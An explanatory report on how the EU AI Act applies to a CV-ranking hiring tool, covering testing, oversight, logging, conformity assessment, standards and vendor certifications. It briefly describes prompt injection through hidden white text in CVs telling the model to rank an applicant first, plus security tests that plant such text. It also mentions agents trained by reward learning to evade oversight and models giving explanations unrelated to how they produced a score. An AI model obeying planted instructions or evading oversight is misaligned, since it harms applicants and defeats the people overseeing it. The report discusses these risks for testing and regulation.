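Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The firm chooses the level, and must state in the instructions how accurate the tool is and how the firm measured this. To test robustness, the firm could submit the same CV as a PDF and as a Word file, or reorder its sections, and record how far the applicant moves in the ranking. Applicants might also hide white text in a CV telling the model to rank them first. To test security, the firm could plant such text in 500 CVs and report how many rose in the ranking. Article 15 does not set a number of attempts or a pass mark.

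The Cyber Resilience Act is a separate EU law on the security of digital products. Under the Omnibus, a tool that falls under that law and meets its relevant conditions also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15.

### What the recruiter sees and the tool records

Article 14 requires the firm to design the tool so that people can oversee it effectively. Recruiters must be able to understand its limits, interpret its scores, override them and stop using it. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to trust a machine too much. The technical file describes and assesses the oversight measures. The firm can build these into the tool, for instance by making recruiters open a CV before they can reject it, or it can ask employers to carry them out.

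A good test of human oversight would hide some badly misranked applicants in the list and count how many the recruiters notice. Article 14 does not expressly require such a test, so a firm could document an override button at length without finding out whether recruiters use it when they should.

The instructions for use under Article 13 are the main document the employer receives. They must cover the tool's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances in which it performs worse, and how to interpret its output. For example, the firm might disclose that it tested the tool only on English and German CVs for office jobs. The firm must include results for particular groups of people only "when appropriate", so it has some discretion over whether to tell employers that the tool works less well for older applicants.

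Article 12 requires the tool to log events automatically. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after sale. The Act sets minimum contents for certain biometric systems but not for hiring tools, so the firm decides what to record. A useful log would contain the versions of the tool and the model, the score, and whether the recruiter overrode it. The firm and the employer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if another law or a contract requires it. Without such a requirement, an applicant who complains after seven months may find that the logs have been deleted.

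### Procedures, monitoring and relief for small firms

Besides the requirements for the tool, Article 17 requires the firm to have a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for controlling its work. These cover matters such as design, testing, data, suppliers, product changes, incidents and staff responsibilities. The firm might, for example, forbid any release until somebody outside the development team has signed the bias report. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the first harmonised standard for the Act, published that month, covers quality management.

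Under Article 72, the firm must also collect and analyse information about how the tool performs after sale. Its monitoring plan is part of the technical file. Under the plan, the firm could compare shortlisting rates by sex each month and have recruiters assess a random sample of low-scoring applicants without seeing the scores. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template, only three months before the requirements apply.

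The plan depends on information that employers hold. If they do not record applicants' ethnicity, the firm will struggle to spot ethnic bias however often it reviews its figures. The firm normally has at most 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it. Serious incidents include breaches of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, and unlawful discrimination in hiring could be such a breach.

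Small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps may use a simplified form for the technical documentation. The Commission has to draw up this form, and notified bodies must accept it. Small and medium-sized companies may also simplify parts of their quality management system, provided they have no partner or linked companies. All providers can scale their quality management system to their size, as long as the tool still meets the requirements. A start-up with ten employees may write a shorter file than a large competitor, but it still has to check for bias.

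### What the employer must do

An employer that buys a compliant tool still has duties of its own. It must follow the instructions, assign trained people with the authority to overrule the tool, and make sure any data it controls suit the tool's purpose. It must also monitor the tool. If it suspects a risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Before using a high-risk system in the workplace, it must inform its workers and their representatives. It must also tell applicants if it uses such a system to make or support decisions about them.

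In many cases, a rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain the tool's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The one-sentence reasons on the recruiter's screen may not be enough. A language model can write a plausible reason for a score even when that reason has little to do with how it produced the score.

Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must also assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. A city hospital would have to do this, but an ordinary private retailer would not. Uuk reports that the Commission has issued a draft template for the assessment and is taking comments until 15 January 2027. Deployers will have to send the results to the market surveillance authority.

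### What the firm cannot learn from its supplier

The firm's file must cover the finished tool, including how another company's model behaves within it. Annex XII entitles the firm to a general description of that model but not to test results. The table compares what the firm is entitled to receive with some of the questions it has to answer.

| What the firm needs to know | What Annex XII provides | What remains unknown |
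|---|---|---|
| Does the model favour some groups among equally qualified applicants? | Type and origin of the training data | Any measured bias, unless the firm tests for it |
| Did the model's training data contain the firm's test applications? | The same general description | Whether the test scores are too high as a result |
| Can hidden text in a CV manipulate the model? | Acceptable use policy, input formats | How often such attacks succeed |
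| Will the model change after the firm has tested it? | The release date and current version | When the supplier will next alter it |

The firm can answer some of these questions by testing the rented model from outside. But if the supplier then replaces the model, the test reports describe a product the firm no longer sells, and the replacement could count as a substantial modification. The firm therefore needs a contract that keeps the model version fixed or at least guarantees early notice of changes.

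The provider and supplier can settle this in the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires. Since the Omnibus, breaches of this rule can lead to fines, which gives a small firm a stronger argument when negotiating with a much larger supplier. However, Article 25(4) does not list test results or notice of updates, so the two companies can still disagree about what the agreement must cover.

Suppliers of free and open-source components don't need a written agreement with the provider, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A firm that downloads a free general-purpose model may therefore need a written agreement with a developer that doesn't know of the firm.

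### How a customer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a company can take on all these duties without developing anything. The European Commission describes three ways this happens. A recruitment agency becomes the provider if it puts its own name on the hiring tool, although a contract can allocate the duties differently. An employer becomes the provider if it substantially modifies the tool, perhaps by retraining it on its own past hiring decisions. A company also becomes a provider if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk.

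Many companies could give an AI system a new, high-risk purpose by accident. Suppose a personnel manager regularly pastes CVs into a general chat assistant and asks it to rank them. If the assistant's maker did not intend it for recruitment, the employer may have changed its purpose in this way and so have to prepare a risk management system and a full Annex IV file. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which will need to explain when everyday use of an assistant counts as such a change.

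The original provider is then no longer the provider of that system but must help the new one. Under the Omnibus, this help includes, where relevant, sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A company does not have to provide it if it has clearly specified that its system must not become high-risk. The maker of a chat assistant can therefore avoid this duty by clearly and consistently excluding high-risk uses, and an employer that ignores the exclusion must produce the evidence without the maker's help.

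### Why AI agents fit these duties badly

The tool described so far only produces a list. Many vendors now sell agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out a series of actions through other software with little human involvement. A recruitment agent might rank applicants, interview some of them by chat, book meetings and email rejections. The Act has no separate category for agents, and an agent that does this work is high-risk, like the simpler tool.

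*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examines how the Act's requirements apply to such systems. Human oversight becomes harder because the agent may send a hundred rejections before anybody looks at its ranking. Training by reward can also teach an agent to evade oversight. For security, the paper recommends enforcing limits on an agent's powers outside the language model. In the hiring example, the email software would block any rejection that a recruiter hadn't approved, whatever the model concluded. A decision is also harder to explain when it has passed through several companies' systems.

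The most serious objection from Nannini and colleagues concerns drift, a gradual change in behaviour during use. An agent that remembers recruiters' feedback may rank applicants differently in June than in January, even if nobody has released an update. The provider has to know whether the change is adaptation it planned for or a substantial modification that requires a new conformity assessment. The researchers conclude that high-risk agents whose drift cannot be traced "cannot currently satisfy" the Act's essential requirements.

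This conclusion rests on legal analysis, including of draft standards from January 2026, and not on tests of commercial agents. It also doesn't rule out every agent. A firm could remove much of the problem by fixing the model version, erasing the agent's memory between vacancies and logging every action, though this would make the agent somewhat less useful. The researchers advise starting with a complete inventory of what the agent can do, which systems and data it can reach, and whom it affects.

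Providers have had little official help with this. The AI Office had published no specific guidance on agents by early 2026, according to the same analysis. Under the Commission's draft of May 2026, interconnected agents with a joint high-risk purpose count as one system, which settles how to classify them but not how to oversee them. Uuk reports that in November the Act's Advisory Forum was still discussing agents as a possible subject for future work.

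### Ways to stay outside the rules

Some firms will look for ways to avoid the work altogether. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, cite estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17% to development costs. They study "avoision", conduct that follows the letter of a law but defeats its purpose, and group the possible strategies by what a firm tries to escape:

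- **The Act's scope.** A firm argues that its product is not an AI system, or keeps it at a distance from the EU market.
- **The rules, through an exemption.** A firm presents its work as open-source or as purely scientific research.
- **A heavier category.** A firm accepts that the Act applies but arranges its product or its role so that fewer duties follow. The researchers compare this with a Chrysler model of 2001, which the company designed to count as a light truck and so avoid stricter environmental rules for passenger cars.

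The hiring-tool firm could argue that its software falls outside the Act's scope because it only advises a recruiter, who makes every decision, and so lacks the autonomy that the definition of an AI system requires. Yew and colleagues call this argument a human veneer. They consider it a real and dangerous loophole, because people tend to rely too heavily on a machine's advice.

The argument looks weak for a ranking tool because the Act's definition expressly includes systems that generate recommendations, and the Commission's draft treats such a tool as high-risk even when recruiters make the final decision. The researchers also acknowledge finding little documented avoision of the Act so far, and they rely on precedents from other fields to show that their strategies are plausible.

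Vendors may find it more practical to exempt themselves under Article 6(3) than to rely on a strained reading of what AI is, because they only have to describe what the product does in modest terms. Yew and colleagues note that other scholars had already criticised this provision as a loophole. An authority can overturn the vendor's assessment later, but nobody has to approve it before the product goes on sale.

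## Who checks a high-risk system before it is sold, and against what standard?

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure that establishes whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, the provider does this assessment itself in seven of the eight areas of Annex III, including hiring, credit, education and law enforcement. A firm can therefore sell a high-risk hiring tool without anybody else's approval.

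### How a provider checks itself

Annex VI sets out this procedure, called internal control, in three steps. The firm confirms that its quality management system meets Article 17. It examines the technical documentation to judge whether the tool meets the requirements on risk, data, logging, oversight, accuracy and security. It then confirms that its design and development process and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale match the documentation.

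In a small company, one compliance officer might do all this in two weeks. She might notice that the bias report covers version 2.1 when the firm is about to sell version 2.3, and send the file back to the developers. Annex VI does not require her to be independent of those developers, to repeat any of their tests, or to show the result to anyone. The firm has to register the tool in the EU database, but an authority sees the file only on request.

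According to the Act's preamble, outside assessment should stay limited at first because professional certifiers had little experience with risks of this kind. Developers also know their own system better than an outside assessor would. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas without a new law, after considering how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies could handle the extra work. Internal control has no track record yet, because nobody will have to use it before December 2027.

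Internal control does not produce a certificate, so a vendor that advertises its hiring tool as "certified under the AI Act" must be referring to something else, such as a certificate for its management system or a private auditor's report.

### What a notified body examines

Biometric systems are the exception within Annex III. They include systems that identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive traits or recognise their emotions. A provider may use internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are technical rules the Commission can adopt when standards are missing. If neither exists, or the provider has applied them only in part, it must go to a notified body.

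Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a company whose software reads shoppers' facial expressions submits its quality management documents and technical file to a notified body of its choice. It also declares in writing that it has not made the same application to any other notified body, which makes it harder to seek out a lenient assessor.

The notified body decides whether the quality management system meets Article 17 and gives its reasons. It then examines the technical file, with full access to the company's training and test data where necessary. It can demand more evidence or further tests, and it must run suitable tests itself if it is not satisfied with the company's. The assessors might see, for instance, that the test images include hardly anyone over 70, and ask for a new test on 2,000 older faces. They can also get access to the trained model and its parameters, but only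 on a reasoned request and after all other reasonable means of checking have failed.

If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate. If it fails because of its training data, the company must retrain it before applying again. After certification, the notified body audits the company periodically, can visit the premises where the company develops and tests its systems, and may run more tests. Under Article 44, a certificate lasts at most four years for an Annex III system and five for an Annex I system, and the notified body can renew it after a reassessment.

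This check is much more demanding than internal control. But the assessors start with documents the company wrote and tests it chose, and they do their own testing only if they find those insufficient, so their thoroughness will depend partly on what evidence they accept as enough.

The company cannot choose its assessor if it intends the system for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions. The responsible market surveillance authority then acts as the notified body.

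### AI inside regulated products

A company that makes AI for medical scanners or lifts follows the assessment procedure in the law on that product, and the Act's requirements become part of that assessment. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that most of these laws draw on a common set of eight modules, labelled A to H, which differ in how much an outside body does. Annex VII of the Act largely mirrors a variant called H1. The two EU laws on medical devices have their own procedures.

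The Digital Omnibus made the AI part of this assessment stricter in one respect. The new Article 43(3) (EUR-Lex) also requires an assessment of the quality management system, followed by the periodic audits described in Annex VII. The original text mainly carried over the rules on examining the technical file.

Some product laws let manufacturers skip an outside assessment if they have applied all the relevant harmonised standards. A manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can still do this, but only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all of the Act's requirements for the AI system.

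Jacobs and colleagues object to relying on product law in this way. AI in a product is high-risk only if the law covering that product already requires a third-party assessment, which depends on how dangerous the product is by that law's standards. They argue that this classification does not adequately account for risks specific to AI, and they doubt that all the procedures borrowed from product law suit AI systems. They work for Germany's national accreditation body, which evaluates the organisations that carry out such assessments, so they know these procedures well, but their employer also has some interest in how widely companies must use them.

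Some products, such as vehicles, have no conformity assessment under the Act. The Omnibus added machinery to this group. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

| What the company sells | Who assesses it under the Act | Longest validity of a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| System for hiring, credit, education or another non-biometric Annex III use | The provider | No certificate |
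| Biometric system, standards fully applied | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers | Four years, if a notified body assesses it |
| Biometric system, standards missing or only partly applied | A notified body | Four years |
| Medical device, lift or toy with high-risk AI | Whoever the product law requires | Five years |
| Machinery or vehicle with AI | Nobody; sector rules apply | No certificate |
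| General-purpose AI model | Nobody | No certificate |

General-purpose AI models, in the last row, undergo no conformity assessment. No notified body examines them, and their providers do not sign a declaration of conformity or affix a CE marking.

### Too few assessors

*Notification*, a page by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that before a company can carry out assessments under the Act as a notified body, an authority must verify that it meets the legal requirements and then notify the Commission and the other member states. The designation covers only particular kinds of system, so a body designated to assess AI in lifts cannot assess facial recognition under that designation.

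There is no reliable published total of designated bodies, although under the European Commission's *Article 35* the Commission gives each one an identification number and publishes a list. BriefGlance's *EU's AI Watchdog* reported in early 2026 that DEKRA, a German testing company, was the first body accredited to audit biometric AI under the Act. Accreditation is a formal finding of competence, and a member state must still designate the body before it can issue certificates.

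Team-NB, an association of medical device notified bodies, warned that a shortage of assessors could "massively hinder" AI regulation, as Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup*. Team-NB's members would benefit from quick and easy designation, but the delays to the Act lend the warning some support. The Omnibus now lets an assessor apply once for designation under both the Act and a product law, where that law has a suitable procedure. Notified bodies for products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the Act. In the meantime, they may assess AI in those products if an authority has already checked that they meet some of the Act's requirements, including those on independence and expertise.

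### The declaration and the CE marking

Whichever procedure applies, the provider draws up and signs an EU declaration of conformity. It identifies the system and states, on the provider's sole responsibility, that the system conforms to the Act and to any other EU law that requires such a declaration. If the system processes personal data, the declaration also states that the system complies with data protection law. It lists the standards the provider used and gives the signatory's name and job title. The provider must keep the declaration up to date and available to authorities for ten years.

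The provider also affixes the CE marking, in digital form if it sells the system only digitally. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number must follow the marking, so a buyer can tell from the marking whether one was involved. A hiring tool will have no number under the Act because its assessment does not involve a notified body.

### What a harmonised standard changes

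The Act's requirements are broad. For example, a provider has to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Harmonised standards are meant to supply the details, such as how to measure accuracy and what to write down. The European Commission has asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the text. The Commission then checks it against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal of the European Union.

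Once the Commission has cited a standard, a provider that follows it has a presumption of conformity. Suppose an authority challenges the hiring-tool firm's quality management system. The firm must show that its procedures satisfy Article 17 if it has followed no standard, but if it has followed a cited one, the authority must show that they do not. The authority can still win, for example by proving that the firm never applied the procedures it wrote down.

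In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission described manufacturers that rely on cited standards as "automatically deemed compliant". The phrase is misleading because compliance is only presumed, and authorities can rebut that presumption. It is also too broad, since the Commission's checklist for citing standards says the presumption extends only to the legal requirements that a standard covers.

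The first standard to reach this stage was EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October. It describes how providers in any sector should set up and maintain the system that Article 17 requires, with rules on governance, documentation and control over a product's life cycle. The Commission asked for a new standard because the goals and definitions of the existing international one, ISO/IEC 42001, did not match the Act's.

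Following EN 18286 can support a hiring-tool maker's claim that it has the procedures required by Article 17, but the standard does not spell out all the technical requirements for the tool itself. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says the standard "changes everything", which overstates its effect for such a firm. CEN-CENELEC also describes it as one of the first building blocks in a larger set. If the tool consistently underrates applicants over 50, the firm cannot answer a complaint under Article 10 or 15 by pointing to its well-run quality management system.

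Each harmonised standard for the Act has an annex that matches the standard's clauses to the legal requirements they cover. In EN 18286 this is Annex ZA, which is the first thing to read when a vendor cites the standard. The presumption of conformity does not cover any requirement missing from the annex, so the provider must show compliance with that requirement in some other way.

### The standards still missing

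Among the remaining standards, the draft on cybersecurity went out for formal comment in May 2026, more than eight months late, according to its catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. The draft on logging has been delayed by over 15 months, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*. The publication dates below come from the same entries and could slip again.

| Subject | State of the standard |
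|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286, cited on 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | Draft of 2026, not cited |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282, publication planned for 12 January 2027 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1, publication planned for 30 May 2027 |
| Data | On the Commission's list of requests, not cited |
| Accuracy and robustness | On the Commission's list of requests, not cited |

The Commission cited EN 18286 about three months after its adoption. If the logging standard appears on schedule and citation takes as long, the Commission will cite it around the start of September 2027. Providers would then have only three months to rebuild how their products record decisions before the requirements apply.

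If a standard is missing, the maker of a hiring tool can still assess its tool directly against the Act, but without the presumption of conformity. A missing standard is a bigger problem for a biometrics company, which can avoid using a notified body only by fully applying standards or common specifications. If the missing ones are not ready in December 2027, every provider of a new high-risk biometric system will need a notified body at the same time, and there may be very few notified bodies available.

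### Who writes the standards

The case for standards is mainly practical. A start-up with ten employees cannot afford to work out from first principles what Article 17 demands, and 27 national authorities could easily reach different answers. A shared text gives companies and authorities something definite to check. CEN-CENELEC also argues that standards turn regulation into "usable engineering practice", and good standards do.

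The main objection is that a technical committee ends up deciding much of what the law means in practice. Commission officials attend some meetings of JTC 21 as observers but do not draft the text. Experts from industry, research and civil society can join through their national standards bodies. But drafting takes years of meetings, and a large software company can spare an engineer more easily than a group representing job applicants can. The European Ombudsman has looked into how inclusive the process is. The Commission offers grants to address possible gaps in inclusiveness, and an EU programme has given more than €7 million to over 900 standards experts.

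Consumer groups have had some access to the standard-setting process. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer organisation ANEC welcomes EN 18286, a quality management standard to which its experts contributed from the beginning. This was perhaps the easiest kind of standard to agree on, since few people object to better record-keeping.

Fundamental rights are harder to standardise than product safety, for which the EU developed this system of standards and assessments. Engineers can often agree on how much weight a lift cable must hold, but there is no comparable figure for how many more men than women a hiring tool may shortlist. A tool can treat the sexes equally by one measure and unequally by another, as in the earlier bias test. A committee that prescribed one of these measures would be taking a position on what discrimination is, which is a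 matter for legislators and courts. If it prescribes neither, the provider will choose the measure, as it chooses the acceptable level of risk under the draft on risk management.

A standard could still be useful without settling the question if it made providers report several measures for each group and explain their choice. Outsiders could then dispute that choice, but they would find it harder to succeed if the provider had a presumption of conformity merely for following the right steps.

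### A self-certification in practice

There is little evidence yet of what happens when developers assess their own high-risk systems. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, January 2026) describes one such attempt. Their system recognises facial emotions for RIOT, an art installation in which a film changes according to the viewer's expression. The researchers used an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, whose long questionnaire covers six aspects of trustworthiness. They assessed two, reliability and fairness, and left out others for lack of time.

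Nobody was maintaining the original software, so the researchers rebuilt it. The rebuilt model sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise, and was right about 54% of the time. Its documentation would have shown little beyond that figure. In the researchers' tests, the model's confidence in its answers was only about 27%, barely above the 25% for a blind guess among four options. The data also contained no information on age, sex or race, so nobody could have checked for bias.

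The researchers then added images, labelled them by demographic group, and trained a larger model. Accuracy rose to 68%, above their 60% minimum, and confidence rose to 79%. The model did slightly better on women than on men, and nearly eight percentage points better on its best-recognised racial group than on its worst. The researchers judged these gaps acceptable and concluded that the system met the catalogue's criteria for both aspects.

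Accuracy was only 46% for people over 70. The researchers could not find more training images of older faces and accepted the result because older people were not the installation's main audience. They add that the problem would have to be fixed before the system could be certified for other uses. Their position is reasonable for an art installation, and they disclosed it, but a company selling a product could apply the same reasoning to any group it considered unimportant to its market.

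They also count the rise in confidence from 27% to 79% as an improvement in reliability, which is questionable. If 79% is the average over the test images, the new model is overconfident, because it is right only 68% of the time. An outside assessor might have pointed this out.

The exercise improved the system and produced useful documentation. It also showed that testing can expose faults that a review of existing paperwork would miss. This is worrying for internal control, where the provider need only examine its own file. Autischer and colleagues stress, however, that they did not establish legal conformity. The Fraunhofer catalogue is neither a harmonised standard nor one of the Act's assessment procedures, and no harmonised standards were available when they wrote. A provider would also need a quality management system, full technical documentation and a plan for monitoring after sale,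 and would have to check that its use of emotion recognition was not prohibited.

Article 43 would also prevent a commercial provider from certifying its own emotion recognition system if no standards covered the requirements, because emotion recognition is a biometric use.

### When an updated system needs a new assessment

The Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if the provider has stopped selling the system and only existing customers still use it. A modification is substantial only if it was unplanned and either affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. The preamble gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

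A provider can avoid repeated assessments by planning changes in advance. The hiring-tool firm could write into its technical file that it will move to newer versions of its supplier's model as long as the tool still finds at least 78% of the qualified men and 78% of the qualified women in a fixed set of 2,000 test applications. A version that passed would then be a planned change. If a version found only 70% of the qualified women, it would fall outside the plan, and the firm would have to fix it or assess the tool again.

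A company with a notified body's certificate must tell that body about changes that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether a new assessment is necessary. Under internal control, the provider decides whether a change is substantial, at least until an authority looks into it, and the provider has an obvious incentive to treat its updates as minor.

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) uses a hospital example to show how unclear the answer can be. A system sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. When an outbreak of respiratory disease brings in many more older patients, the provider retrains the system overnight for about a month, adds constraints to make it fairer to these patients, and changes how it explains its results. Hospital engineers also make changes. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists that it is the same system,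 but many clinicians think it needs a full reassessment.

Ferrario proposes that a system remains the same only if it keeps its function, the standards it has to meet, and its overall level of performance against them. By this test, the hospital probably has a new system, unless the provider had planned the changes. He doubts that planning can solve the problem in general. He calls it "practically untenable" to expect providers to foresee every permissible change, especially for systems built on generative AI.

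His remedy is a composite score for accuracy, safety, fairness and other qualities, with a new assessment when the score falls into a lower band. Providers would not have to reassess a system after every small fluctuation, but the score could hide serious harm, since a gain in accuracy might offset worse treatment of older patients. The Act's definition is stricter here, because a change that affects compliance with a single requirement can be enough to meet it.

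In the hospital case, the provider has licensed the system to twelve institutions, and local changes could soon leave them with twelve different versions under one name. Ferrario points out that the Act has no test for when two systems in use at the same time count as the same one. An authority that found a dangerous fault in one hospital's version would have to establish which of the other eleven also had it, and the provider's original assessment might help little.

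## What does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or a SOC 2 report establish?

Since the maker of a hiring tool will assess its own product, an employer who wants an outsider's opinion has to look elsewhere. Vendors often offer an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or a SOC 2 report, neither of which the Act requires. An employer can learn a good deal from either about how the vendor runs its business. But neither establishes that the tool ranks applicants fairly, even when the auditor is competent and honest.

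### How a company earns the ISO certificate

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control its work with AI. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, as the certification firm Schellman explains. The organisation must define what the management system covers (clause 4), make its leaders responsible (5), plan for risks (6), provide staff and keep records (7), carry out its plans (8), check the results (9) and correct what went wrong (10). It must also assess how its AI could affect individuals and society.

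Annex A lists controls, which are specific measures such as recording where data came from or checking suppliers. The company chooses the controls that suit its risks and lists them in a statement of applicability, which must also justify any it leaves out. Two companies can therefore hold the same certificate and use different controls. For example, a hiring-tool firm that rents its model might exclude a control on acquiring training data because it doesn't train models. That would be a fair reason, but the employer would then know less about a likely source of bias.

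The audit has two stages, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, a guide from an industry association. In stage 1 the auditor reviews the management system's documents and design, and in stage 2 she checks whether the system works in practice. Suppose a company requires somebody outside the development team to sign every bias report. The auditor would read that rule in stage 1. In stage 2 she might pick six recent releases, look for the signatures and interview the person who signed. She would not normally repeat the bias tests. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year to check that the company is maintaining the system.

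Certifiers have their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006:2025. According to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, it adds requirements for AI to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. An accreditation body checks whether a certifier is competent. For example, according to AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, Schellman certified AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and the ANSI National Accreditation Board accredited Schellman. The Board belongs to an international forum whose members' countries recognise the certificate.

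Accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 is separate from the AI Act's system for designating notified bodies, so being accredited to certify companies under the standard does not make a firm a notified body. ISO/IEC 42001 is also not a harmonised standard for the Act, so a certificate gives its holder no presumption of conformity.

### What the holders say their certificates cover

Several large AI companies hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, with very different scopes. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* gives a broad scope, "consumer and business AI products and models", in the company's role as an AI producer and AI provider. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* lists only Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023* names the company's AI platform, Agentforce and Slack AI.

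These statements use ISO's names for roles, in which a producer develops AI products and a provider supplies products or services that use AI. An "AI provider" on a certificate may therefore not be the provider under the Act, who has the legal duties.

Companies tend to describe the certificate more generously than its scope allows. In *ServiceNow achieves ISO certification for its AI management system*, Elmer (2025), the software company's general counsel, writes that the certification "validates that ServiceNow AI capabilities meet rigorous standards". A buyer should rely instead on his more exact footnote, which says the scope is "limited to the Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) supporting ServiceNow AI", in accordance with a statement of applicability dated 22 August 2025.

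When Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate, it listed testing to verify that "systems behave as intended" among the key elements of its framework. An auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for such tests and follows it. Judging whether the systems behave as intended also requires knowing what the tests found and how good they were.

Scope matters just as much in hiring software. Workday, which sells personnel software, lists HiredScore AI for Recruiting under SOC 2, and HiredScore under the information security standard ISO 27001. Its list for ISO 42001 includes payroll, talent management and many other products, but not HiredScore. Going by that list, an employer would be wrong to assume that Workday's ISO 42001 certification covers the recruiting tool. A rival, Eightfold, reports in *Certified, recognized, trusted* that its certificate covers it as a developer of AI, a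 provider of AI services and a user of other companies' AI. An employer would still need separate evidence of how Eightfold's software ranks people.

A product can also change a great deal while its maker stays certified. The technology site Neowin reports that Microsoft 365 Copilot passed again in 2026, after Microsoft added Anthropic's Claude models to a product that had run only on OpenAI's. Help Net Security's *Microsoft's Copilot trust test* has "zero findings" in its headline, where a finding means a departure from the standard. Zero findings is a good result for Microsoft's governance, but it gives no error rate for Copilot with either company's models.

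### What a SOC 2 report covers

A SOC 2 report contains an independent accountant's opinion on a service company's controls, mainly those that protect customers' data and keep the service running. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria, which fall into five categories: security, availability, confidentiality, processing integrity and privacy. Every report covers security, and the company chooses which others to add. OpenAI's report covers all but processing integrity. Workday says its report covers all five for its Enterprise Products group, but does not say the same of HiredScore.

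SOC 2's processing integrity category concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately, judged against what the system is meant to do. A recruiter's hiring tool could therefore read every CV and calculate each score exactly as designed, and still mark down everyone with a career break because of that design.

The two types of report differ in what the auditor examines:

- **Type I** covers the description and design of the controls on one date. The auditor might confirm that on 30 June the firm had a suitable procedure for removing former employees' access within a day.
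- **Type II** also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months. The auditor might pick 40 people who left during the year and find that 37 lost access on time. The report would list the other three as exceptions.

A Type II report is much better evidence because it shows what the company did as well as what it planned. It is also more informative than a one- or two-page ISO certificate because it describes the controls, the auditor's tests and the results. Companies usually share it only under a confidentiality agreement, but some, including Workday, publish a shorter summary called a SOC 3 report.

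The scope again varies by product. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists whether each of eight business products is in scope for three audit programmes: SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and the privacy standard ISO 27701. Six products are in scope for all three. ChatGPT Business and Presence, a platform for voice and chat agents, are each in scope for only two.

The AICPA is revising SOC 2 and is taking comments on new criteria until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). A separate draft would change how a company must describe its system (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). Reports from the next few years may therefore follow different versions, and a buyer comparing two vendors should check which version each auditor used.

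### Certificates that include tests of the product

The accounting firm Sensiba, which sells audits of both kinds, says that ISO 42001 "does not measure whether a particular agent's safeguards actually work". A start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, in 2025 to fill that gap. According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, it has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. They address risks such as an agent taking unauthorised actions or obeying hostile instructions hidden in a document, for example as white text in a CV.

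The vendor begins by choosing which agent to certify. AIUC looks for gaps in the vendor's policies and safeguards and works with the vendor to close them. The Cloud Security Alliance says this process typically takes four to eight weeks, including the audit. AIUC also runs the technical tests, while an outside auditor examines the vendor's policies and operations. The British certifier BSI offers this audit, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. The certificate lasts 12 months, and the tests must take place at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from the software vendor Fin.

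This schedule suits agents better than an annual review of procedures. The tests also produce evidence about the product. CFO Dive reports that the accounting firm KPMG had its aIQ Capture platform certified after more than 900 tests, including attempts to provoke false statements and to plant hostile instructions. KPMG said the testers found no critical or major vulnerabilities. A customer would still want to know how many less serious ones they found and how many of the tests resembled the customer's own work.

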